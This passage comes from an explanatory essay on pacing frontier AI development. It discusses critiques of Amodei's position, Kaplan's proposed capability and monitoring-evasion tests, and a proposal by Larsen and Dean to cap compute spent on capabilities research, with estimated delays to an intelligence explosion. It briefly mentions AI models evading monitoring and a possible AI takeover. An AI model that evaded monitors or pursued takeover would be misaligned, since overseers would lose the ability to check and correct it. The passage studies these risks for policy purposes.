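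Critics doubt that this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei merely asserts that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, but considers even the industry's best practices far from adequate for superintelligence. Lifland expects that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, which the United States can't safely accept without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious.

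Kaplan himself proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a broad capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how closely humans remain involved. Evaluators would have access to unreleased models, because those are the most likely to accelerate research.

These additions fix the largest flaw in a loss cap, because the index counts gains from reinforcement learning. They help less with deciding where to set the cap, because an average over many benchmarks can hide a single dangerous ability, and a test for evading monitors covers only that ability. Kaplan's measures of research speed would show how fast frontier AI is advancing, and so how quickly evaluators have to work.

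### Limiting research instead of training runs

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps to improve capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research cuts this to 19 per cent. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, and some to safety research and detecting misuse.

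The AI Futures Project estimates that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. It estimates shorter delays for the other measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
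| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | 1 year until an intelligence explosion |

The estimates come from the group's own modelling, have wide uncertainty, and refer to slightly different events. The ranking is more credible than the numbers, because a limit on research slows everything that makes models stronger, including experiments, data, post-training and training runs, while delaying one run affects only that run.

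A research limit also doesn't require a forecast of where an ability will appear. It reduces $r$ for every ability, including those nobody has named, and prevents much of the backlog that builds up behind a training cap. However, it doesn't set a level at which training has to stop. If the next model is the dangerous one, a research limit only postpones it, and Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

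Compliance with the plan would also be hard to measure. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, because much safety work also makes models more useful. An auditor would have to decide, for example, whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably counts toward the 15 per cent.
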